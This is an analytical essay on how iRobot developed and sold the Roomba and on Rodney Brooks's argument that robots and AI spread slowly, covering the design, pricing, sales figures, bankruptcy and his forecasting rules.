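# Rodney Brooks on the Roomba's slow path to market and what it says about the spread of AI

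## How iRobot came to build the Roomba, 1990 to 2002

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who led the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded several robot companies. The best known is iRobot, which he started in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. In September 2002, after twelve years and many unsuccessful ventures, iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner and the first robot that households bought in large numbers to do a chore. Brooks later became known for arguing that robots and AI take much longer to spread than people expect, and the Roomba's history is one test of that argument.

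Mobile robots of the 1970s built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through it and then moved, which took a great deal of computing. A cart that Hans Moravec built at Stanford could avoid obstacles in a room, but it moved only a metre every fifteen minutes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), Brooks worked on similar lines until December 1984, when he spent a month with his in-laws in Thailand, watching insects and wondering how creatures with so few neurons could do so much. He decided to drop the model and the plan. Allen, the first robot he built this way, ran three simple rules in layers. The lowest made it move away from anything its sonar detected. The second made it wander. The third sent it toward distant places, overriding the second rule but yielding to the first whenever an obstacle came near. Genghis, a later six-legged walker weighing about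 a kilogram, ran on an 8-bit processor with 256 bytes of memory, according to VentureBeat.

Machines like these made good lab demonstrations, doing a task under conditions their makers controlled. Deployment at scale is much harder. It means routine use by large numbers of paying customers, with the manufacturing and support this needs. In 1989 Joe Jones, an engineer at MIT's AI laboratory who later joined iRobot, built Rug Warrior, a small robot with bump sensors and a bottle brush for a sweeper. It collected some fake dirt during a demonstration, but Jones admits in *Don't Fear the Robot* that it was not robust enough to clean his apartment floor. In Xconomy's *The iRobot Q&A* (2012), Angle said he had been most surprised over the years by how long everything took. He said a software demo can become a product in weeks, and sometimes already is the product, but the distance is far greater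 in robotics. In IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*, Jones said the work between a demo and a product includes "the necessary but boring stuff" of testing, compliance, inventory, manufacturing, distribution, customer service and repair.

### Fourteen business models

The founders first planned to send a rover to the Moon and sell the movie rights. In *Iterate Again*, Angle recalls that they got as far as flight tests of a robot named Grendel aboard a very small spacecraft at Edwards Air Force Base. Brooks's reason for the plan was cost. In an interview published as the Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Inside iRobot*, he says that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was then talking about a $12 billion mission to put a robot on Mars. He doubted that anyone would ever find the money, and thought that small robots with small processors could go for much less.

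The Moon mission never flew, and iRobot needed income. Brooks had soured on venture capital at Lucid, an earlier software company, where he felt investors had pushed the firm into a business it was bad at, so iRobot took none. It built research robots to order, asking for half the price in advance, and later added research contracts with the American and Japanese governments. Brooks says it never had a financial plan that showed it surviving for more than three months. He dates the first outside investment to about 1998, when the company had some 30 people in six divisions "doing totally different stuff".

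Brooks counts 14 failed business models up to 2002. Angle, who ran the company, once put them on a slide, and the host of Version History's *Roomba* (2026), a podcast episode on the product, reads him some of the entries: robots to stimulate production in oil wells, educational robots for museums, royalties on toys, and robots to clear landmines. Angle calls these "profitable failures", meaning that somebody else paid for them, though he also says that iRobot took many years to turn a profit. iRobot's *Build A Rover, Send It To The Moon, Sell The Movie Rights*, an essay he wrote for the company's thirtieth anniversary, explains the arrangement. A large partner with money and a sales channel covered iRobot's costs in return for complete control of a project, including the right to cancel it. iRobot put off any profit until there was a product to earn it from, so when a project was cancelled,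 the company lost mostly time. In 2002 two businesses finally worked, the Roomba and a line of robots for the military.

### What the failed businesses left behind

Brooks had long been thinking about robot vacuum cleaners. In an MIT paper of about 1983 or 1984, he imagined tiny robots that would clean a floor and leave the dirt in the middle for a bigger robot to collect. He still owns a prototype vacuum that he, Angle and Greiner built in 1992. When Angle introduced himself as the head of a robot company, people asked when he was going to clean their floors. He would ask whether they would pay $5,000, and they would say they could hire a cleaner for that money. So iRobot knew for years that people wanted a cleaning robot, but it had none at a price they would pay.

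In the mid-1990s, iRobot's engineers gained the first skill they had been missing, how to clean floors, through a contract with SC Johnson, the maker of cleaning products. They built a large robot that swept, wet-mopped and burnished a commercial floor in one pass, where cleaners had needed three. Tennant, which makes floor machines, licensed the three-in-one mechanism but discarded the robotics, which suggests how little the market then valued robots.

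iRobot learned about manufacturing costs from the toy business. In 1997 Brooks spent a few weeks in Taiwan with a manufacturer who was making Tamagotchis, the hand-held virtual pets, a million at a time. He remembers hearing an argument over the phone about whether a plastic case should cost four cents or three and a half. iRobot then worked with the toy company Hasbro to develop My Real Baby, a doll with facial expressions, which came out in 2000 (Wessling 2025, *Looking back at iRobot's diversification attempts through the years*). A factory in Shenzhen built the doll and later the first Roombas. Angle says he asked Hasbro for its catalogue of gears and learned that there was none, because toy makers design and mould whatever gears they need, and that the cost of a toy roughly follows the weight of its plastic. Until then iRobot had machined its robots out of aluminium and used connectors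 that cost $75 each.

The navigation came from a third strand, according to Angle, who told Version History that the original Roomba's search algorithms were mine-hunting algorithms iRobot had developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Garfinkel (2002) had already written in *iRobot Roomba*, a review from the month after launch, that the "crop-circle" algorithm came from a robot for clearing minefields. Angle also made the general claim in NASA's *No Stone Unturned* (2013).

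But the crop circle is only the outward spiral with which the robot starts, and it does little of the cleaning. In Jones and Mass's patent on the coverage method, *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, the robot leaves the spiral when it hits something or has travelled a set distance, such as 6.3 or 18.5 metres. At its normal speed, that takes a minute at most. For the rest of the run it bounces off obstacles and follows walls, using simple prioritised behaviours like those in Brooks's MIT robots. VentureBeat traces the early movement rules to his research, and Jones explains the control program without mentioning mines. Brooks credits cleaning mechanisms and cheap manufacture with making the product possible. The minefield work probably supplied the spiral, and perhaps some practice at covering ground without a map, but it does not account for the navigation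 as a whole.

### A robot for $200

Before the Roomba, Electrolux was already selling a robot vacuum cleaner, the Trilobite, for about 2,000 euros, but Brooks did not regard it as a consumer product. iRobot set a shelf price of $200 for its own robot and tested every design decision against it. To make a profit at that price, the company needed very cheap parts and could spend only about 50 cents on the processor. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rodney Brooks*, he describes adding days to MIT trips to Taipei to visit small chip companies in Hsinchu. They sold old processor designs with much of the silicon stripped out, and he had to work out whether what remained could still run a robot. He chose a Winbond chip and recalls, from old emails, that it had 512 bytes of working memory, enough for only a short paragraph of plain text. In their patent, Jones and Mass specify a Winbond chip with 256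 bytes, plus 16 kilobytes for the program, though the production part may have been different.

The Roomba had no map because the sensors needed to locate it were too expensive. People advised Jones to program the robot to remember where it had been and not go there again, but he points out that this assumes the robot can determine its current position. Counting wheel turns is not enough, because wheels slip and the errors add up. In about 2000, a sensor system good enough to determine the robot's position would have added more than $1,000 to the cost, five times the price of the whole product.

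The team also had to compromise on cleaning power. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied the Roomba's battery in about a minute. Jones and his colleagues instead used the rotating brush of a nineteenth-century carpet sweeper, which needs very little energy, and counted on frequent runs to make up for shallow cleaning. A focus group liked the robot but halved the price it was willing to pay after learning that it contained no vacuum. Jones then found that, with a very narrow inlet, a three-watt vacuum could match the air speed of a normal one, so the team added it. In MIT Technology Review's *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?*, Greiner says the team left out a remote control, a charging station and a scheduling feature to keep the price down.

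That left the Roomba with one chore on one level of a house, with a person nearby. Brooks emphasizes the handle, which let the owner lift the robot off a tangle of cords. The Roomba that Garfinkel reviewed sucked up a headband under his daughter's bed and stopped until he turned it over and pulled the headband out. A failure like that took the owner half a minute to fix and hurt nobody, so iRobot could sell a robot that sometimes got stuck.

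### How it covered a floor

Jones and Mass describe a robot with two bump sensors at the front, four infrared sensors looking down for stairs, one infrared sensor on its right side for walls, switches that tripped when a wheel lost contact with the floor, and counters on the two drive wheels. By timing the delay between the first bump sensor's signal and the second's, the program could estimate the angle of a collision and sort it into one of six regions. The body was round, with the drive wheels on its diameter, so that the robot could always turn on the spot to get out of a corner.

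The software consisted of behaviours that all ran at once, each of them able to send commands to the motors. When two conflicted, the one with the higher priority won. The main ones were these:

- **Straight line**, the default, at about 0.3 metres a second.
- **Spiral**, in which the turning circle widened steadily, with successive passes close enough to overlap.
- **Bounce**: after a collision the robot turned to a random new heading away from the obstacle and drove on. The "random" numbers came from the last digits of a timer.
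- **Wall following**, which took over after somewhere between 6 and 15 collisions and kept the robot along an edge for a random distance of up to about five metres.
- **Escape** routines for when the sensors suggested that the robot was stuck.

Random motion sounds like a poor way to clean a room, and a small calculation shows how poor. The figures are illustrative, though close to those in the patent. Suppose a robot sweeps 0.05 square metres a second in an empty room of 20 square metres. Moving in perfect rows, it would finish in 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. Moving at random, it sweeps 1/400 of the room each second, at a place that has nothing to do with where it has already been. Any given spot therefore escapes one second of sweeping with probability 1 − 0.05/20. To escape *t* seconds it must be lucky *t* times running, which gives

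$$\text{missed share} \approx e^{-0.05t/20}$$

After 400 seconds, when the orderly robot is done, the random one has missed 37% of the floor. After 20 minutes the exponent is −3 and the missed share is about 5%. Reaching 98% coverage takes about 26 minutes, roughly four times as long as the orderly robot needs for the whole floor. Jones and Mass put the ratio at about five for high confidence of 98% coverage. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that the formula treats a continuous path as a series of independent throws. Garfinkel reported a battery life of up to 90 minutes, enough for two rooms of 16 by 20 feet. At 45 minutes a room, the same formula leaves about 1% of each unswept. The design thus replaced a positioning system worth over $1,000 with extra running time, which the owner could spend doing something else.

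The calculation doesn't hold in a furnished room, because furniture divides the room into chambers. Jones and Mass compare the robot to gas released in one chamber, which eventually spreads everywhere but for a long time stays mostly near where it started. The program includes wall following because following an edge now and then carries the robot through the gaps. The robot also had trouble when it met two hazards at once, such as a wall behind it as it backed away from a stair. The earliest version had perhaps half a dozen behaviours, but Jones told IEEE Spectrum that there were more than 50 by the time the team had dealt with the special cases. He and his colleagues felt smug when they came across imitations that evidently had only the first six.

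### How much of the delay was a search for a product

Looking back in the iRobot anniversary essay, Angle comes close to presenting the company's history as a plan. He writes that iRobot learned to manufacture from business model number 3 (toys), to clean from number 8 (industrial floors), and to navigate from number 11 (landmines). Brooks is less flattering. When his interviewer suggested that living on advance payments must have made iRobot disciplined, he preferred the word "scrappy". "We didn't start with the market," he said of those years. They had started with technology, which he thinks was wrong. Angle agrees when he talks about strategy, and ranks a technology looking for a solution among the worst ways to run a start-up.

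The dates favour Brooks's version. Jones and a colleague, Paul Sandin, proposed the robot to management in the summer of 1999 under the name DustPuppy, and it went on sale a little over three years later. The company had spent the previous nine years on other things. Computing power does not explain the wait, since the robot in the patent had no more working memory than Genghis. In 1992 iRobot lacked a cleaning mechanism, money, and any idea how to build cheaply. A company that had wanted a vacuum cleaner from the start might have looked for these much sooner, but the evidence does not show that it would have. Starting with the right product did not guarantee a quick result either. Jones had the idea in 1988 and took it to another firm, Denning Mobile Robotics, where it got as far as a proof of concept, according to Reese (2015), in *Joe Jones*.

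The last three years were slow because of technical problems, not the choice of market. The first DustPuppy prototype took two weeks to build and cost $10,000. In *What iRobot Taught Us About Home Robots*, Maney recalls Angle saying in 2003 that the team got the robotic part right early, expected the cleaning to be easy, and then spent 18 months on it. About two weeks before the design had to freeze so that the factory could cut its moulds, the latest prototype failed to pick up a patch of test dirt. Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched from below. He found that the brush threw the dirt into a cloud, and much of it fell back out instead of landing in the bin. A slightly longer shroud around the brush fixed the problem a day or two before the deadline.

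The three men also disagree about where the product came from. Brooks traces it to his old paper, the 1992 prototype and the company's growing skill at cheap manufacture. Jones traces it to Rug Warrior and a later proposal that two engineers had to persuade their managers to accept, and Engadget's *Hitting the Books* likewise calls the Roomba his brainchild. Angle's account falls somewhere between the two. He describes an engineer coming to him once the obstacles had been overcome, though he now remembers the request as $15,000. These accounts can all be true. There were already plenty of ideas and prototypes for a robot vacuum cleaner by 1999, but a company that could make one for the price of a toy was new.

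Brooks and Angle disagree about that price. Brooks believes the Roomba succeeded because iRobot was strict about keeping costs low, while Angle now thinks $499 would have been the right launch price. Angle has some support from Garfinkel, whose friends guessed $600 and $800 when he showed them the robot in 2002. But the focus group halved its offer over a single detail, and people who guess a high price won't necessarily pay it. The lower price helped iRobot sell the first 70,000 robots by Christmas, and those robots exposed a mistake that no demonstration could have caught. iRobot had designed the Roomba to run for 150 hours, the standard for a good European upright vacuum, which its owner might use for half an hour a week. Roomba owners ran theirs for about an hour a day, and the machines wore out within months.

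## How far and how fast the Roomba spread, 2002 to 2026

### The first Christmas and the year after

The Roomba went on sale on 18 September 2002. Brooks told the Lex Fridman Podcast that iRobot built and sold 70,000 by Christmas, three times what its board had authorised. Angle told Xconomy that the company had set out to sell 15,000. iRobot's *Prospectus* (2005), issued when the company went public, reports product revenue of just under $7 million for 2002, which just about fits Brooks's figure. Spread over 70,000 robots, that is $99 each, about half the shelf price. Shops might well have paid that, but it leaves no revenue for the other products iRobot sold that year, so the true number of Roombas may have been a little lower.

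At first only Brookstone stocked the robot. Sharper Image, a rival gadget chain, had backed out. The only person at Brookstone who took Angle's call was a catalogue buyer on her first day in the job. He went in, ground Cheerios into the conference-room carpet and let the Roomba clean them up. She fetched her boss, who fetched his, and so on up to the head of purchasing, who said he couldn't consider anything above $200. About two weeks after the launch, Brookstone called to ask how many more iRobot could build.

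Demonstrations mattered because hardly anyone believed that such a small machine could clean a floor. In StationLM's *iRobot* (2026), a transcript of the podcast *How I Built This*, Angle says Brookstone found that a Roomba running over scattered dirt at the front of a shop drew people in from the mall. He also did the Cheerios trick for journalists, and got more than a hundred articles with no advertising budget. He told Version History that for about the first decade, whether people bought a Roomba depended on whether they believed it worked.

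Angle remembers the price test differently from Jones, whose focus group halved its offer. In Angle's account, people offered about $50, roughly the cost of the battery, for a prototype that dragged a cloth across the floor, but several hundred dollars if it was a vacuum cleaner. Both men are recalling events from long ago and may have different prototypes in mind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

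After that first Christmas, iRobot expected to sell 300,000 robots in 2003. By early December, Angle says, it had sold 50,000 and had 250,000 in stock. Then sales tripled overnight, because Pepsi had put a Roomba in a television advert with the comedian Dave Chappelle without telling iRobot, and the stock sold out in six weeks. A total of about 300,000 for the year is believable. iRobot reported that consumer unit sales rose 69% in 2004, so a million Roombas sold by the end of that year implies about 345,000 in 2003. But the 69% rise contradicts Angle's recollection that sales tripled in 2004. iRobot also added eight retailers in 2003 and spent heavily on promotion, which helped sales alongside the advert.

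### How many robots

The best early totals come from iRobot's filings, including its *Form 10-K* for 2008 and another from about a year earlier. The figure for the first million comes from *The history of the Roomba* (Kerr and Krasnove, 2013). Later totals are round numbers from the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Colin Angle*, recorded in about 2019; *iRobot*, a profile by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency; and Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

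| Date | Total sold | What the total counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | 70,000 | Roombas | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| 2004 | 1 million | Roombas | Kerr and Krasnove |
| November 2005 | over 1.5 million | Roombas | iRobot |
| About the end of 2007 | over 3 million | home robots | iRobot |
| December 2008 | over 4 million | home floor-cleaning robots | iRobot |
| About 2019 | over 25 million | all consumer robots | Lex Fridman Podcast |
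| 2024 | over 50 million | all iRobot robots | WIPO |
| July 2026 | 55 million | cleaning robots | Brooks |

Only the first three rows count Roombas alone. Angle speaks of "50 million Roombas", but the later totals include mopping robots and other machines. They also leave out other companies' robot vacuums and include machines that owners threw away years ago.

These totals limit how many homes could have had one. The United States had roughly 117 million households in 2008. If each of iRobot's 4 million floor-cleaning robots had gone to a different American home, about 3.4% would have owned one. The real share was lower, because some robots went abroad and some replaced older ones. By the same reasoning, at most a fifth of households had an iRobot product in 2019, and probably far fewer. Kerr and Krasnove report that in 2013, eleven years after the launch, robots made up 15% of the $6 billion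 market for vacuum cleaners costing over $200. That figure seems to come from Angle, who gave it to Xconomy that year in *New Roomba Is Key to iRobot's Home of the Future*.

### The growth rate

From one million in late 2004 to 55 million in mid-2026 is 21.5 years, so the cumulative total grew at

$$55^{1/21.5} - 1 \approx 20\%\ \text{a year}$$

For comparison, Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He calculates the annual growth as 38% (it is nearer 37%) and calls that very high for any complex technology.

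The Roomba's growth looks slow by comparison, partly because it is measured over a longer period. A cumulative total's percentage growth nearly always slows as the total gets larger. Between 2004 and 2008 iRobot's total grew by about 41% a year, faster than Falcon 9's. If it then grew at a steady rate until 2019, it averaged about 30% a year over the eight years after the millionth Roomba. The Falcon 9 total also includes every flight of a reused booster, while each Roomba is counted once however often it runs. And SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches, whereas iRobot had to persuade millions of separate households to buy.

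Annual sales are more informative for the later years. iRobot sold about a million home robots in 2008, an average of about 2 million a year over the following decade, and about 5 million a year between 2019 and 2024. Since then the average has been perhaps 2 or 3 million a year, though this estimate could be well off because the totals are so heavily rounded.

### Was $199 too cheap?

The disagreement between Brooks and Angle over the launch price is hard to settle, because iRobot launched the Roomba only once. Angle's main evidence for $499 is that iRobot kept raising its prices afterward. Its last models under him cost about $1,000, and he says the best part of the market is now around $1,500. But people paying those prices were buying robots that could map a house, and by then they knew that robot vacuums worked. In 2002 the one chain willing to stock the Roomba wouldn't go above $200.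 Greiner told MIT Technology Review in 2006 that the Roomba had succeeded because it cost about as much as an ordinary vacuum cleaner, while earlier robots at $1,500 or $2,000 had not been worth the money.

Brooks's experience at Rethink Robotics, a company he co-founded in 2008, points the same way. He wanted to sell a $3,000 robot arm with plastic gears to workplaces that had never owned a robot. His engineers asked for a metal gearbox, which they expected to take six weeks and which took two years, and the chief executive wanted a second arm. The finished robot, Baxter, cost $25,000. Only factories that already had robot arms would consider it, and they demanded a precision it was never meant to have. The higher price had left Rethink with the wrong customers. (The company's collapse had other causes as well, including the failure of several attempts to sell it.)

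Probably no shop would have sold a $499 Roomba in September 2002. Angle's case for a higher price is stronger for the years just after, when iRobot was losing money and replacing worn-out robots for free, sometimes five times for the same owner. By 2008 its Roombas ranged from $129 to $549, so within six years the company had found some customers who would pay more.

### From enthusiasts to everyone else

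Sales levelled off in about 2008 and 2009, which Angle blames on the recession and a shortage of new enthusiasts. He had always said that the perfect Roomba was one its owner never saw or touched. Then someone pointed out that nobody would hire a cleaner who refused to be spoken to. More cautious buyers wanted to give the robot a small job, such as the floor around the kitchen table, and trust it with more if it did well. To find the kitchen table, the robot needed the mapping that iRobot had left out of the first model to save money. Angle credits this change with raising sales from hundreds of thousands a year to millions.

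iRobot also had a reputation problem. Entrepreneur's *Inside the Subtle Marketing Shift That Changed Roomba's Fortunes* reports that the company surveyed customers and found that owners were satisfied, while people without a Roomba knew about it but doubted that it would clean well enough. An iRobot executive concluded that this was "a marketing issue". Those doubts had some basis, though. Jen Tuohy, who now reviews robot vacuums for The Verge, got her first Roomba in about 2004. She would start it before work and come home to find it stuck a metre from where it had begun. She got rid of it and didn't have another until she began testing them for her job.

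### No second Roomba

iRobot tried to repeat its success. It followed the Roomba with Scooba, which washed floors, Dirt Dog, which swept workshops, Looj, which cleaned gutters by remote control, and Verro, a pool cleaner that another firm had developed. None of them became a second main business. Brooks stayed for nine years after the launch and says the company was "always trying to find what the next home robot would be". In 2021 he said its main product was still the Roomba.

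Each new chore needed its own machinery, and had to be tedious enough that people would pay to avoid it. Greiner says Scooba reused the Roomba's navigation but needed a new cleaning mechanism that kept clean and dirty water apart. Soap also made the robot's wheels slip, so the engineers worked with Clorox on a less slippery cleaning fluid. Angle says iRobot designed Roombas that climbed stairs, but the benefit did not justify the cost. Brooks still expects a large market for robots that help old people at home, but said in 2021 that robots were not yet capable enough to make it profitable.

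### Rivals, Amazon and bankruptcy

For years iRobot had little competition. Kerr and Krasnove date the first serious rivals, Neato and Mint, to 2010. iRobot bought Mint's maker for $74 million in 2012, and the next year won a German injunction against a Chinese competitor, Shenzhen Silver Star. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes*, written when iRobot had sold 25 million robots, gives the company's estimated share of the robot vacuum market as 88%. The host of *How I Built This* says its share of the world market peaked at nearly 70%.

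Chinese companies then overtook iRobot. Many rivals navigated by laser, which could map a home faster than iRobot's cameras, and Angle complains that they persuaded customers lasers were the more advanced technology. In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, but the deal collapsed after American and European competition regulators objected. By June 2025, iRobot (2025) was disclosing that its lenders had repeatedly waived a requirement that its auditor report no doubt about its ability to stay in business. In December 2025 it filed for Chapter 11, which lets American companies reorganise their debts under court protection. Picea, a Chinese contract manufacturer, took it over.

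Angle blames the regulators and says the United States chose to hand the industry to China. Gary Cohen, who was running iRobot when it went bankrupt, says in TechRadar's *There were many years of issues* that the failed sale to Amazon was not the cause. Each has an interest in his own version, since Angle ran the company during most of those years and Cohen arrived late. Amazon's money would surely have helped, but iRobot had fallen behind on technology before the sale failed.

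The bankruptcy is weak evidence about demand for robot vacuums. People kept buying them, often at several times the original price and increasingly from other companies. iRobot's own totals therefore understate how far the machines have spread, especially in recent years.

### Where the time went

The Roomba took 14 years to go from idea to product if the idea was the one Jones had in 1988, and nearly 20 if it was the one in Brooks's MIT paper. Angle now thinks a company with the right skills could have sold a Roomba for $300 ten years earlier, because it needed no technical breakthrough. That is easier to say in hindsight, since no company had those skills at the time.

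The finished Roomba reached its first buyers within a few weeks. Once people could watch it pick up cereal in a shop, enough of them wanted one that stores sold out by Christmas.

The Roomba took well over a decade to go from its first buyers to mass use. iRobot needed about two years to sell its first million robots and around 17 to reach 25 million. In that time it had to make them last, stop them getting stuck, enable them to map a house, and win over people who had already decided that they didn't work. In 2021, Brooks listed "the sheer hardness of getting people to adopt a new technology" among the reasons robot companies fail.

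## Brooks's argument that deployment is slow, 2017 to 2026

By 2021 Brooks had been making this argument in public for four years. In September 2017 he came across a news report predicting that robots would take half of existing jobs within 10 to 20 years, with American grounds-maintenance jobs falling from a million to 50,000. He asked how many robots were doing that work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answered zero to both. Brooks (2017) then described seven errors that he thought led to such forecasts.

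One error is to judge a machine as if it were a person. A person who can describe a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park can also say whether a Frisbee is edible. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce that caption but couldn't say whether a Frisbee is edible. People who see a robot do one task therefore tend to overestimate what else it can do.

The last error concerns the speed of deployment. Web companies can release new features almost hourly because another copy of a program costs next to nothing and they can withdraw a bad version. Each additional piece of hardware costs a substantial amount, and its owners keep it for decades. The US Air Force still flies a model of the B-52 bomber that it introduced in 1961, and expects to fly it until at least 2040.

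Brooks's main example is the programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs most factory machinery. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, and engineers still program it as though they were wiring 24-volt relays. To change how a line works, a factory typically needs consultants for weeks, then tradespeople to do the rewiring. One large maker of this equipment told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. On the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain such controllers.

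The example explains why factories are slow to replace equipment that works. It applies less to the Roomba, whose owners didn't have to remove anything to use it.

Brooks quotes the futurist Roy Amara, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and he thinks AI will probably follow that pattern. He also expects robots to improve more slowly than computers. A computer chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep shrinking its parts for fifty years. In a 2025 interview that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks says that machines lifting real loads can't shrink like that. He guesses that they are at most four times larger than they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four.

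### A rule for estimating dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of forecasts reaching to 2050, with dates attached so that readers could hold him to them. He marked each one NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050). To choose the dates he used a rough rule:

- If nobody has demonstrated a thing in a lab, it is a very long way off, even if the physics allows it.
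- If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off.
- If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may arrive before too long, provided anyone wants it.

Electric cars were easy by this standard, because carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. The hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers through long tubes in sealed capsules, was hard because its builders would have had to invent nearly everything, including a way to help people stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station.

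The rule ranks technologies but doesn't predict how many years each will take. It fits the Roomba reasonably well. In 1989 Rug Warrior was only a prototype, and a product was 13 years away. By 1999 iRobot could combine existing brushes, cheap chips and toy-factory methods, and the product took three more years. But it is much easier to sort a technology into the right category in hindsight.

Brooks then gives a case in which his own rule would have failed. The original internet protocol, IPv4, allowed for only about 4 billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that the addresses would run out. They had defined a replacement, IPv6, by 1996. In 2010, the target date for switching all traffic to IPv6 was 2012. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used IPv4, and at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the kind. There was no technical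 obstacle to the switch, and Brooks says he would have expected universal adoption by about 2010.

IPv6 is good evidence that people can put off a useful change for a very long time, but a poor guide to how long they usually take. Engineers found ways to fit more devices into the old address space, which made the switch less urgent. A network also gains little from switching before the others do, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner works just as well if the neighbours don't have one.

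### Four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks argued that forecasters go wrong by jumping between processes that run at very different speeds. He doesn't mention the Roomba, but its dates can be compared with his.

| Process | Time Brooks allows | The Roomba |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to a solid lab demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much more | About 5 years, from his MIT paper to Rug Warrior in 1989 |
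| Hype | No fixed length, but it can build up within a year or so | Little before the launch |
| Deployment, from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | About 17 years from launch to 25 million iRobot home robots |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of use at scale | No sign of it after 24 years |

The research figure depends on where one starts counting. Rug Warrior built on mobile-robot work going back to the 1970s, and it was a weak demonstration of cleaning.

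For software, Brooks's example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Companies were selling versions of it 15 years later. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Linux now runs most back-end systems and billions of mobile devices. Microsoft, however, had good reason to hold out because it sold a competing system. By 2012 Linux already ran a large share of the world's web servers and every Android phone, so choosing an earlier end date would be just as reasonable and would give a shorter time.

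A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the reader wanted to feel special. That is a poor answer to a factual question, because past overconfidence is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the speed of adoption never changes. Brooks himself has given reasons why robots might now spread faster. In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* (2024), he pointed out that digital maps and Wi-Fi, installed for people, now help robots too, and that small companies can buy cheap motors and batteries from the supply chains of mass-market products. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), the slides for a talk, he calls this a golden age for deploying robots.

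The four time scales also leave something out. Research ends with a lab demonstration and deployment begins with a finished product, but the Roomba spent 13 years between the two. Brooks deals with that stage in the third of his laws of robotics, which he published in 2024. According to Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the lab demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each further ten years adds another nine. If *T* is the number of years since the demonstration, and at least ten, the law amounts to

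$$\text{share of attempts that fail} \approx 10^{-(2+T/10)}$$

or one in a thousand after ten years and one in ten thousand after twenty. He offers this as a lesson from nearly five decades in robotics, without data. Adding the stages together gives at least 40 years from a research idea to mass adoption. The Roomba took about 35, counting from Brooks's MIT paper to the 25 millionth robot.

### Where the Roomba comes in

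Brooks rarely uses the Roomba's history as an example of slow deployment, though it would make a good one. He usually brings it up to explain why a robot succeeded. The 2018 post doesn't mention it.

Brooks (2021) says in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that nearly every successful deployment of AI either keeps a person in the loop or does a job in which failure does very little harm. His example of the second kind is the Roomba. If it misses a patch of carpet, nobody is hurt, and it will probably clean the patch next time. This is why early Roombas could sell even though they fell well short of 99.9%.

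The first of Brooks's three laws is that a robot must be able to do what its appearance leads people to expect. The Roomba is a flat disc, so people don't expect it to climb stairs or clean windows. The second law is that robots must not get in people's way, especially when they fail. Hospital delivery robots break this law when they block a nurse pushing a patient to emergency treatment. In his 2024 tips, Brooks adds that the Roomba was easy to sell because it needed only an ordinary electrical outlet in the home. When the writer Martin Ford asked whether there would ever be a consumer robot that people found indispensable, Brooks said the Roomba wasn't indispensable, but that it did something useful at a price people would pay.

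Brooks is also cautious about generalizing from the Roomba's success to other jobs. A reader of the 2017 essay objected that robot lawnmowers were already on sale, so the number of robots doing grounds maintenance wasn't zero. Brooks replied that mowing a home lawn was very different from commercial groundskeeping, just as the Roomba was an entirely different machine from iRobot's earlier commercial floor cleaner, which had a more powerful processor.

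In July 2026 Brooks said that nobody had yet demonstrated in a lab the robot he had forecast, one that could find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Companies film their humanoid robots in "homes" that are sets, with wide walkways and no people. "Real homes are hard," he wrote, adding that he could say so with conviction because iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots in them. That experience is good evidence about clutter and cords, but weaker evidence about handling objects, which a Roomba doesn't do.

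### The case against the humanoid timetable

Humanoid robots have few of the Roomba's advantages. They cost far more, they look as if they can do anything a person can, and a large one can injure somebody when it falls.

Makers of humanoid robots want a single machine that can take over manual jobs without anyone having to rearrange the work. In September 2025 Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that this requires hands nearly as good as human ones, and that the usual training method won't give robots that dexterity. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known makers, planned to train their robots on video of people doing tasks. Supporters of this approach point to speech recognition, image labelling and large language models, where learning from huge amounts of data worked very well. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first prepared the data using methods developed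 over decades. Speech systems, for example, drew on telephone engineers' work on which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

Brooks thinks touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. He also thinks companies are training their systems to learn the wrong thing. The systems learn to turn current sensor readings into an immediate action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

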